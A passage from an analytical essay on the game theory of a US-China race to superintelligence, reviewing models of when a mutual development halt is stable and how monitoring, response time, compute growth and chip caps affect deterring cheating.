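The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If being first is worth 10 more than being second, and a careful country still has a 30 per cent chance of winning against one that accelerates, the gain is 2. If the shared loss is above 2, the game has a second equilibrium, in which both countries are careful.

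Abraham and colleagues assume that the United States and China see the same benefits and risks. They conclude that the two countries could align on caution if both came to believe that the risks outweighed the advantage of being first. In their model, though, one country always ends up building AGI, so caution is closer to pacing than to a halt.

Washington and Beijing have no such shared view, at least in public. Trump went from calling the danger a hoax in September 2026 to wanting some joint guardrails in November. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* says that Xi has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, and that a layperson can hardly know what to make of this.

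### How much danger is enough

The same essay, published in August 2026, argues that the danger is already great enough for an agreement. It responds to a post by Hunter Ash, who thinks nuclear deterrence is the wrong comparison. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear superintelligence think building it is the same as "firing" it. The loser of the race would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

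The essay answers with a small model. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side wins and keeps control of its AI, it gains W and the other side loses the same amount. There is a chance p that the winner loses control, which costs everyone D. A country that races alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD, so it would rather join its rival in a pause if

p > W / (W + D)

If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, much as Ash says. It falls to 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so the essay concludes that the AI companies' own estimates imply cooperation with China should be possible.

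The algebra is right, but a stag hunt just above the threshold is of little use. In the same model, a country should pause only if its confidence that the rival will pause is at least (1 − p)W / pD. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence is 100 per cent at a 10 per cent risk, 63 per cent at a 15 per cent risk and 44 per cent at a 20 per cent risk. Ash's worry about losing matters here because how bad losing would be affects how much trust the rivals need, even though the essay is correct that it doesn't affect which game they are playing.

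Another weak point is the assumption that a pause leaves everyone no worse off than today. A reader of the essay replied that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual decision-maker live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. A leader who believed that would see a long pause as a heavy loss and might accept a much higher risk to avoid it.

A government that dismisses rogue AI as science fiction might still see other dangers as reasons to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes war between great powers more likely, because each side has reason to fear the other's success. They think the race also threatens liberal democracy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also counts misuse and the spread of dangerous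 systems among the risks that could create conditions for cooperation.

### A moratorium for selfish reasons

States could also want a moratorium purely out of self-interest. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the state that built it as well as that state's rivals, whereas a missile mainly threatens the enemy. The essay *The Selfish Moratorium* makes this argument, summarising a formal model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). One co-author of the model is Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for such a moratorium.

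In the model, a state that races has a better chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses runs no such risk. The table applies the model's formulas to two equally capable states and shows how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the gain from winning safely, for pausing to be the better choice.

| Conditions | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
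|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about the race | 1.6 times as bad | 8.9 times as bad |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner gains less over the loser, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In each row, the states are in a stag hunt for values between the two figures. Uncertainty helps because a state that doubts whether a sprint would succeed has less reason to risk one.

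A large gap between the states creates a different problem. If the leader starts with an 88 per cent chance of winning and there is little uncertainty, it will pause even if its rival races, once a catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower has less to lose by gambling, so it will race until that ratio reaches 3.6. Between those ratios, the leader stops and the follower carries on, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". This is a reason to prefer a halt between near-equals, although near-equals are also the most tempted to race when they take the danger less seriously.

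The pause in this model is more attractive than a real one would be. When both states pause, one of them still ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence, so each state is comparing a risky chance with a safe chance at the same prize. A halt that lasted for decades, or ended before anyone had solved the safety problem, would be worth less, and governments would have to be more frightened to keep to it.

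Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, international summits and the creation of government safety institutes. They also count President Biden's 2023 executive order as a sign that warnings drive policy, but Trump has since rescinded it. *The Selfish Moratorium* concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they would lose.

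It is also unclear how much China wants to win the AI race. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* replied that the race is mostly an American idea, and that Chinese policy documents concentrate on spreading cheap models through industry. But Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Alibaba's plan doesn't establish what the Chinese government would give up, but an American official could reasonably cite it as evidence that China wants to win.

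### Shared ruin and the "suicide region"

If everyone would suffer in a catastrophe, you might expect a worse catastrophe to make everyone more careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it has no such effect. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each side. If the winner takes everything, the two sides can expect

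first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

the other side: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose V is 10, I is 1, D is 20 and AGI has an even chance of being safe. A country that deploys first expects to lose 6, while a country that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 10. Both therefore hurry to deploy AGI, even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". The region grows with the size of the catastrophe. If no rival were going to deploy, deployment would be worth the risk only if V were above 22, or above 102 if D were 100.

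The result depends on the premise that if you wait, your rival deploys anyway. Tan acknowledges this, saying the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. But the model leaves out the outcome in which neither side deploys and both get 0. Suppose your rival might hold back if you do. With the numbers above, waiting is better than deploying if the chance that the rival goes ahead is below 60 per cent. If D is 100 instead of 20, that threshold rises to 92 per cent. So a larger shared catastrophe does deter racing, provided there is some real prospect that the other side will stop.

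Tan describes the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt. The model explains well why a race can continue even when everyone in it expects to lose, but it can't show that a halt would be unstable once both sides had stopped.

Tan also infers that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", won't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This is too strong even within the model, where a country wins the prize only if its AGI is safe. The probability of a catastrophe therefore affects whether a country wants to deploy first, even though the size of the catastrophe cancels out. In the example, a country that came to think AGI had less than a 10 per cent chance of being safe would no longer want to deploy first.

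Fear of catastrophe can make the race worse when each side trusts only itself. A country that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's also expects going first to make catastrophe less likely, and this benefit grows as D increases. Tan calls it the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, each of whom can believe his company is the safest, though they can't all be right.

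More competitors can have a similar effect. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

### Deciding without knowing the rival's plans

A government might accept that it is in a stag hunt and still not know how far to trust its rival. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a 2026 essay, argues that this uncertainty rules out a pause, however dangerous superintelligence may be. A secret project can look like ordinary research until it reaches a decisive level of capability, so a government can't usefully estimate the chance that its rival is cheating.

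The essay therefore uses a rule called minimax regret, which needs no probabilities. You work out the most you could regret each choice, then pick the one with the smallest maximum regret. The worst regret from pausing is that a rival wins and dominates you permanently. The worst regret from racing is that others catch you and respond with sanctions or even a military strike. The essay treats permanent domination as far worse, so it recommends racing.

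This calculation treats winning as a reward. A reader objected that a country that breaks a pause may lose along with everyone else, in which case it has little reason to cheat. The essay's author replied that the reward for winning would then be a matter of chance, but that nobody could verify what a rival was doing either way.

Once the danger is included, minimax regret no longer always favours racing. At the higher risks in the worked example, the most you could regret is 0.15 if you pause and 0.1 if you race, so the rule favours racing. But if the risks are 60 per cent with one racer and 70 per cent with two, those figures become 0.11 and 0.2, and the rule favours pausing. With two options on each side, minimax regret favours the same choice as assuming even odds that the rival will pause. The essay's claim that a pausing country must be almost certain its rival will pause too is therefore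 wrong in general. At risks of 60 and 70 per cent, about 35 per cent confidence that it will is enough.

The essay's author makes a better point in the discussion below it: the countries most likely to break a pause are the ones that care least about safety. If a lone cheat caused a catastrophe 80 per cent of the time instead of 50, the confidence needed in the original stag hunt would rise from 60 to 64 per cent. The increase is small only because the example already assigns almost no value to living under a victorious rival.

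### Earlier models of the race

Researchers were modelling AI races well before anyone was seriously negotiating about them. They mostly assumed a race would happen and asked what would make it more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The teams differ in skill and can gain speed by skimping on safety, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. In one case, giving up all precautions gains a team as much as the largest possible difference in skill, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. The two-team risk falls to zero if the teams are only half as hostile to each other.

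When each of the two hostile teams learned how skilled it was, the risk rose from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble.

In this model a disaster is never worse than losing, and no team can choose to stay out of the race. Armstrong and colleagues could therefore measure how reckless a race would become, but not whether a halt would be stable. Roussel and colleagues built on their work and found the stag hunt partly because they allowed a disaster to be worse than losing.

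Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that the better-performing state doesn't always win. They found that when rivals learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut back on safety to get ahead. On balance, openness is safer than secrecy except when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. As an example of secrecy causing a race, they mention Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

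American and Chinese models are only months apart, so publishing their exact capabilities could encourage both sides to take risks if a small lead would be decisive. But for a halt, each country needs to know whether the other has stopped, which it could learn without finding out exactly how good the other's models are.

The rivals' hostility matters in other models too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

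A different approach treats careful and careless development as strategies that spread when they succeed, as in Skyrms's work on the stag hunt. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, found that if careless developers work one and a half times as fast and the prize is near, carelessness spreads unless it brings at least a 78 per cent chance of disaster. Everyone would be better off being careful once that chance exceeded 33 per cent, so between the two figures the race harms all the developers. Copying a rival's good behaviour works well to prevent this only when the prize is distant.

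Those figures are probably too optimistic for superintelligence. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a version of the same model, in which a disaster harms only the careless developer. A catastrophe that also hit the careful developer would remove much of the advantage of being careful.

### Moving governments from one game to the other

Evidence of danger could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but both governments would have to accept the evidence and each know that the other did. The type of evidence also matters, because an impressive demonstration of a dangerous AI might convince leaders that superintelligence is close and extremely valuable as well as risky. Suppose it raised the risks in the worked example to 50 and 60 per cent, and the value of winning alone from 1 to 1.5. A lone racer would then expect 0.75, more than the 0.6 from mutual restraint, and the game would still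 be a prisoner's dilemma.

This is a more precise form of Aschenbrenner's argument that any government alarmed enough to stop would also see dominance within reach. It suggests that advocates of a halt should look for evidence that developers can't control their systems, and be wary of evidence that mainly shows how powerful those systems are. Han and colleagues similarly warn that announcing that AGI is imminent could speed up the race and weaken precautions. Progress on safety could backfire too, because reducing the risk without removing it could turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

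Making victory less valuable makes a pause more attractive even if governments don't become more worried. Suppose the winner in the example had to hand over part of its gains, so that winning was worth 0.7 and losing 0.4. At the original risks of 20 and 30 per cent, a lone racer would expect 0.56 and would do better to join a pause. The game would then be a stag hunt, and a country would need only 43 per cent confidence that its rival would pause. Tan, whose model is much more pessimistic, also finds that sharing the prize makes countries wait longer before deploying.

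A country with superintelligence might be strong enough to break its promise to share. Countries would have more reason to believe in sharing that began before anyone had won, for instance through joint projects or shared access to chips. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* tentatively proposes a similar arrangement in which American and Chinese companies work together. Early sharing would also help the weaker side catch up, so the leader would have to value a more stable relationship over the part of its lead it would lose.

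Rivals already in a stag hunt only have to convince each other that they will cooperate. Some company leaders describe their position this way. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and analyses what happens when each of two firms suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops.

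If the firms trust each other very little, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Detecting a rival's stop faster can at first make matters worse, because each firm is then tempted to wait until the other has stopped.

Trust may matter less when the danger is very high. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the risk depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research. A firm with a clear lead can therefore reduce the danger by pausing, even while its rival is still catching up. Of the paper's racing and pacing strategies, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both are at intermediate levels, and only pacing is when the danger is high. The model concerns two profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think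 it might also apply to the United States and China. The model initially assumes that each firm can see the other's progress, and pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems.

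## How cheating can be deterred, and why the time to respond shrinks

In a policed halt, each country would gain by resuming development if no other country responded. The others can deter a country from cheating only if they would be likely enough to notice in time and would then do something that country wants to avoid. The simplest such response is to resume development themselves.

### The threat of going back to the race

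Suppose two countries decide each year whether to stay halted. Let T be a country's payoff in a year when it cheats and the other doesn't respond, C its payoff when both stay halted, and R its payoff when both race. (In the small games at the beginning, R stood for mutual cooperation.) If either country cheats, both race in every later year. Let q be the weight a country gives to each year relative to the one before. A low q can mean that the country is impatient or that it doubts the game will continue, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it makes little mathematical difference which.

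A country that complies gets C every year, while one that cheats gets T once and R from then on. Complying is at least as good if

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The top of the fraction is what a country gains in the year it cheats. The bottom is that gain plus what the country loses in each later year by being in a race instead of a halt. A worse race lowers the fraction, which makes the halt easier to sustain. Payoffs of 4, 3 and 2 give the 50 per cent threshold of Skyrms's trigger strategy, and payoffs of 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0 give 32 per cent.

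This argument is weaker if the pause has a fixed end date. Nobody can punish cheating in the last year, so both countries cheat then. Knowing this, they have no reason to comply in the year before, and so on back to the start. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real people play long games with a known end much as they play games without one, except in the final few rounds. A pause in AI development might also unravel less than the theory implies, because a breakout takes months to produce an advantage, and one begun just before the planned restart would not finish in time.

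Mistakes are harder to deal with. A country that responds to any violation by racing for ever will do the same after a false alarm. Tit for tat, which copies the other side's last move, is more forgiving. But if both players occasionally err, each error sets off a long exchange of retaliation, and over a long game they do no better than if they had chosen at random. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they average 2.5 instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating. When mistakes are rare, players do better by overlooking some apparent violations, and a formula in the encyclopedia implies that with these payoffs they can overlook half of them. Governments could hardly ignore half of all suspected superintelligence projects, because a single real one might defeat them.

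### When one breakout can settle the race

The threat of a future race deters a country only if there will be a future in which to carry it out. Suppose a breakout has a chance b of being decisive, in which case the cheat keeps the payoff T for good. The condition for restraint then becomes

q × (1 − b) ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

If the threshold is 32 per cent and q is 0.9, restraint holds when a breakout has a 60 per cent chance of being decisive but fails when the chance is 70 per cent. Above 68 per cent, restraint fails no matter how patient the countries are.

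This is one reason arms agreements are harder to sustain than trade agreements. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, points out that tit for tat depends on prompt retaliation. Lipson also quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who thought cooperation was easiest when a state "will not suffer greatly if others exploit it" but will be much worse off in the long run if cooperation collapses. Lipson thought such situations were more common in economics than in security. A country whose trading partner breaks a promise can raise its own tariffs, but a country that has lost a race to superintelligence may have no way to respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that technology races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

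### How long a follower needs to catch up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much time a country would have to respond to a breakout. The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months if the leader develops at full speed.

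The follower progresses in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a, while diffusion, the progress it gets from the leader's published, leaked or copied work, closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains, δ. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG and disappears after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG / a

T* is the catch-up time and is unrelated to the payoff T. The ratio u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. Suppose u is 3.9 and diffusion closes 13.2 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The catch-up time is then ln(4.9) / 0.132, or about 12 months, even though the follower was only six months behind when the leader stopped. Catching up takes twice as long as the initial lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. A follower that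 copied nothing would need only six months.

In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as AI improves and compute grows. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Gan inferred that share, which nobody has measured, from a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from scenarios by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The simple formula gives a share of 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

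The 12 months may be too long, since Scher and colleagues estimate the nearest Chinese company's catch-up time at about six months. This difference greatly affects the rest of Gan's argument.

Even without an agreement, the leading country could pause for as long as its rival needs to catch up. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent if two countries race at full speed. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, and to 27 per cent if both countries pause for that long. The leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for longer, but a joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7 per cent.

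These figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI ends the danger from its rival's AI, perhaps by intervening against it. If each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes developing it, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe.

In the simulation, a leader that slows down alone can raise the global risk. Capping the leader's monthly risk makes its own development safer but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, because the cap slows the leader most when its models are most capable. This lets an unrestrained follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader gives 5 per cent of its compute to making models more capable and 25 per cent to safety, the global risk is 41 per cent.

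### What monitoring must achieve and what countries will pay

To find out when a joint pause would hold, Gan gives each country four possible payoffs. Survival is worth 1, and full control over the outcome is worth another 4. Gan then lowers each payoff to account for the risk of catastrophe and the cost of developing AI or pausing.

| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Share of control | Cost | Payoff |
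|---|---|---|---|---|
| You cheat and nobody answers (T) | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both stay halted (C) | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| You wait while your rival advances (S) | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Mutual restraint, for example, is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The order of the payoffs makes this a prisoner's dilemma, so only monitoring can sustain the halt. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence on which to base the values of survival and control. The dates that follow can therefore be used to compare arrangements, but not to predict how long a real treaty would last.

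A country that cheats in this model can't later change its mind. If inspectors find the secret project in time, the other country resumes development and both get the race payoff. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection is at least (T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2, or 32 per cent. This threshold equals the weight a country in the repeated game had to give to a future race to be deterred from cheating.

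The response window, w, is the catch-up time minus the time the other country needs to restart. Monitoring produces m findings per month, on average, while a secret project is running, so the chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach the 32 per cent, m must be at least ξ / w, where

ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383

With a window of 12 months, that means 0.032 findings per month. At this rate, inspectors would take an average of 31 months to discover a secret project.

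This is weak deterrence, because cheating is a bad bet but a country that tried it would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Most governments would probably want that chance to be lower before they staked their security on a treaty. Cutting it to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. Each country gains C − R, or 1.5, from a halt, and in the example one unit of monitoring costs each of them η = 27. They will therefore pay for at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings per month, enough to catch a cheat about half the time at the start of the halt. Putting the two limits together, a halt is possible only if

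ξ / w ≤ (C − R) / η

With these numbers, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the halt is worth if the window is shorter than 6.89 months.

Even when the condition holds, racing remains an equilibrium too, so the countries still need some reason to trust each other at the outset.

The price counts only resources, not the security risk of letting inspectors in, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, but inspectors might raise false alarms and a government might dispute the evidence. Any doubt about the findings would use up some of the time left to respond.

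### Why the time to respond shrinks

A halt freezes capabilities, but companies can keep installing chips to serve customers. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year. A secret project that begins two years into the halt therefore starts with four times the research capacity of one that begins on the first day, and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner.

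| Month of the halt | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from the halt after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

After month 18.9, the time to respond falls below 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would be willing to pay them enough. Comparing the two countries' best models would give no warning of this, because the leader's advantage would be the same as on the first day.

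A fixed standard for inspectors would also go out of date. A promise to find any secret project within ten months would be good enough at the start. But by month 12, a follower would need only 8.61 months to catch up, so inspectors who took the full ten months would find the project too late.

Gan wrote the paper partly to test Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. This five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in the example, so it would need better terms than those in the example.

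The model may exaggerate the danger from the follower, however, because Gan counts being overtaken as a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader after 12 months. But the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6, even if it waits for the planned restart at month 36. Once the follower is ahead, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed. Being overtaken therefore matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to attack the leader's computers or force concessions.

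### What changes the date

The date at which the halt stops being supportable depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the halt is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The other country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
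| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |
| The leader would get 55% of the control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

Cheaper monitoring helps more than anything else in the table. With monitoring at half the price, a three-year pause could probably last to its end. The 31.8 months in the second row is when the model stops applying, not when the pause collapses. Gan's example is a 36-month pause, and after month 31.8 the planned restart would come before a cheat could catch up.

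A slow response uses up the window just as slow detection does. Each month the other country needs to restart shortens the halt by about four months. The United States needed about seven months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union did in 1961. With that delay, the window in Gan's example would be only five months on the first day, and the halt couldn't start. Countries would therefore have to keep data centres and research teams ready to resume at short notice, but this would also leave them ready to begin a breakout themselves.

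Near-equal rivals may accept a freeze more readily, but they have much less time to respond to a breakout. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the price of monitoring would allow the halt to start, because the response window would then need to be only 3.45 months.

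If two countries have exactly equal AI, one that cheats has no gap to close and takes the lead immediately. How long a halt can hold then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is enough, the halt never starts. If it takes a lead worth 12 months, the halt can be sustained until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, until month 22.8.

Gan's standard follower is probably weaker than China. The follower does its own research only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, and it copies nearly everything else. Chinese companies probably do more original research than that. If they could catch up in six months, a halt at Gan's standard price would not be supportable even on the first day.

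This complicates trading chips for limits, because better chips would also let a Chinese breakout succeed sooner. Washington could gain time by better protecting its companies' secrets. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3 months.

The leader might cheat too. Gan's main example assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. But if a leader's breakout becomes decisive once the leader has made the progress that now takes 12 months at full speed, growing compute shortens that window as well. The date then moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

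Joint safety research lengthens the halt by making it more valuable. In Gan's simulation, if the follower matches the leader's safety research during a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe falls by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Applying the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game raises the payoff from restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and the countries will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough to sustain the halt. The research doesn't speed up a breakout, and inspectors already watching the data centres might be able to check the research at little extra cost.

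### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Deterrence also fails if the cheater expects no response. When a government learns that its rival has broken the halt, it can resume development, which makes a catastrophe more likely, or stay halted and let the rival win. Its threat to resume is credible only if its payoff from racing, R, is higher than its payoff from staying halted, S.

In Gan's example, resuming development after a rival cheats recovers half the control over the outcome, worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. That outweighs the 0.6 in extra spending and 0.2 in extra risk to survival, so resuming is worthwhile. But if a race carried a risk of catastrophe above 53 per cent and nothing else changed, waiting would be better. The rival could then cheat openly, and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

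When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the simulation, where a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather lose than race, so its threat to race isn't credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat credible, and the halt can hold from then until month 10.4. It is unclear how the countries would get through the first six months.

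A halt is also hard to sustain when the danger is too low. If the chance of catastrophe from full-speed development is 25 per cent instead of 75, the threat to resume the race is credible from the start, but the halt is worth less to the countries, so they will pay less to protect it. The halt can then be supported for only a few days, or for 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much. In this model, governments have to be frightened enough to pay for inspections but not so frightened that they would never resume the race.

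A halt can still hold under extreme danger, because the danger can turn the game into a stag hunt, in which a country complies even if nobody would respond to its cheating. With the payoffs in Gan's example, this happens once the risk from one country racing alone passes 34 per cent. The worst combination is a leader that is terrified of a race and a follower that isn't, since the follower has a reason to cheat and no reason to expect a response. That leader would need a punishment that didn't involve building more dangerous AI.

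### If the agreement also capped chips

The window in Gan's model shrinks only because compute keeps growing. An agreement could limit that growth too, by restricting how many AI chips companies may make or install.

If research capacity stopped growing on the first day of the halt, Gan's equation for the follower would give a catch-up time of about 15 months, and it would still be 15 months two or five years later. The cost of monitoring would no longer rise, and this problem would not limit how long the halt could last. A later cap on research capacity would keep the catch-up time from shrinking further but would not restore the time already lost.

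A chip cap would make the halt less attractive to both countries, because demand for existing AI would probably keep growing while the supply of chips stayed fixed. If the cap raised the cost of halting in Gan's example from 0.2 to 0.5, the shortest acceptable window would rise from 6.89 to 13.6 months. Even a permanent 15-month window would then exceed the minimum by only 1.4 months.

The cap would also have to cover hidden chips, since a secret project would use those. Better algorithms could shorten the time to respond even with a fixed number of chips, unless the agreement also restrained research. Still, if compute keeps doubling every six months during a halt, cheating gets easier every month, so a long halt without a chip cap looks very hard to sustain.

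### Paying the follower with knowledge

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), an earlier paper, models a bargain that needs much less monitoring. The follower gives up the pursuit of transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the balance of power, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. The model includes no inspectors, although the paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is best known for nuclear inspections.

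Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the follower, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts its own research, the bargain ends and they permanently return to competing. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, while the follower gets useful technology without paying for the research. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new methods. The leader keeps advancing, so this is not a halt, but it relies on the same threat of permanent competition.

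The main result of *The IAEA Solution* is that when the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works if the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower only one discovery behind would rather race, and if the follower is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing. In Gan's model, a wider gap gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout, but in *The IAEA Solution* it can also remove the leader's reason to make a deal.

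Stafford and Trager also consider a case where the follower can do research in secret and the leader cannot check. For some parameter values, the follower cheats and the bargain collapses. The bargain survives when transformative AI is probably many discoveries away, or when accidents are likely or costly, because by cheating the follower would risk losing a steady supply of technology for a small chance of winning. So a bargain can hold without inspectors while no single breakout is likely to be decisive, but it would become less secure as transformative AI got closer.

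Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it as a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building one within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft from late 1967, and the final treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. The historian Dane Swango denies that the United States meant this as a trade. Some studies suggest that countries receiving such help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The same could happen with AI if the knowledge the leader shared were useful for building stronger models.

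The leader could pay the follower to stay out, but in the model such deals often fail. The leader moves further ahead each year until the follower can no longer threaten to catch up, and then the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. A halt would remove this problem, because the leader stops too and the follower's threat to resume remains effective. The leader could therefore offer money, access to its existing models or help with safety research, none of which would shorten the time to respond as much as sharing its training methods would.

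## What inspectors can and cannot verify

In Gan's model of deterrence, monitoring is a number of findings per month that countries buy at a fixed price. Real inspectors would have to find the AI chips, work out how their owners use them, and check that researchers aren't developing methods that need fewer chips. With today's methods, inspectors could find and count the chips in large data centres. Small sites are much harder to find, and research is harder still to check.

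### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and limit smaller activities. Because chips differ in speed, the draft counts them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training an existing model further | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
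| Training below those two limits | Above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Any other training | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

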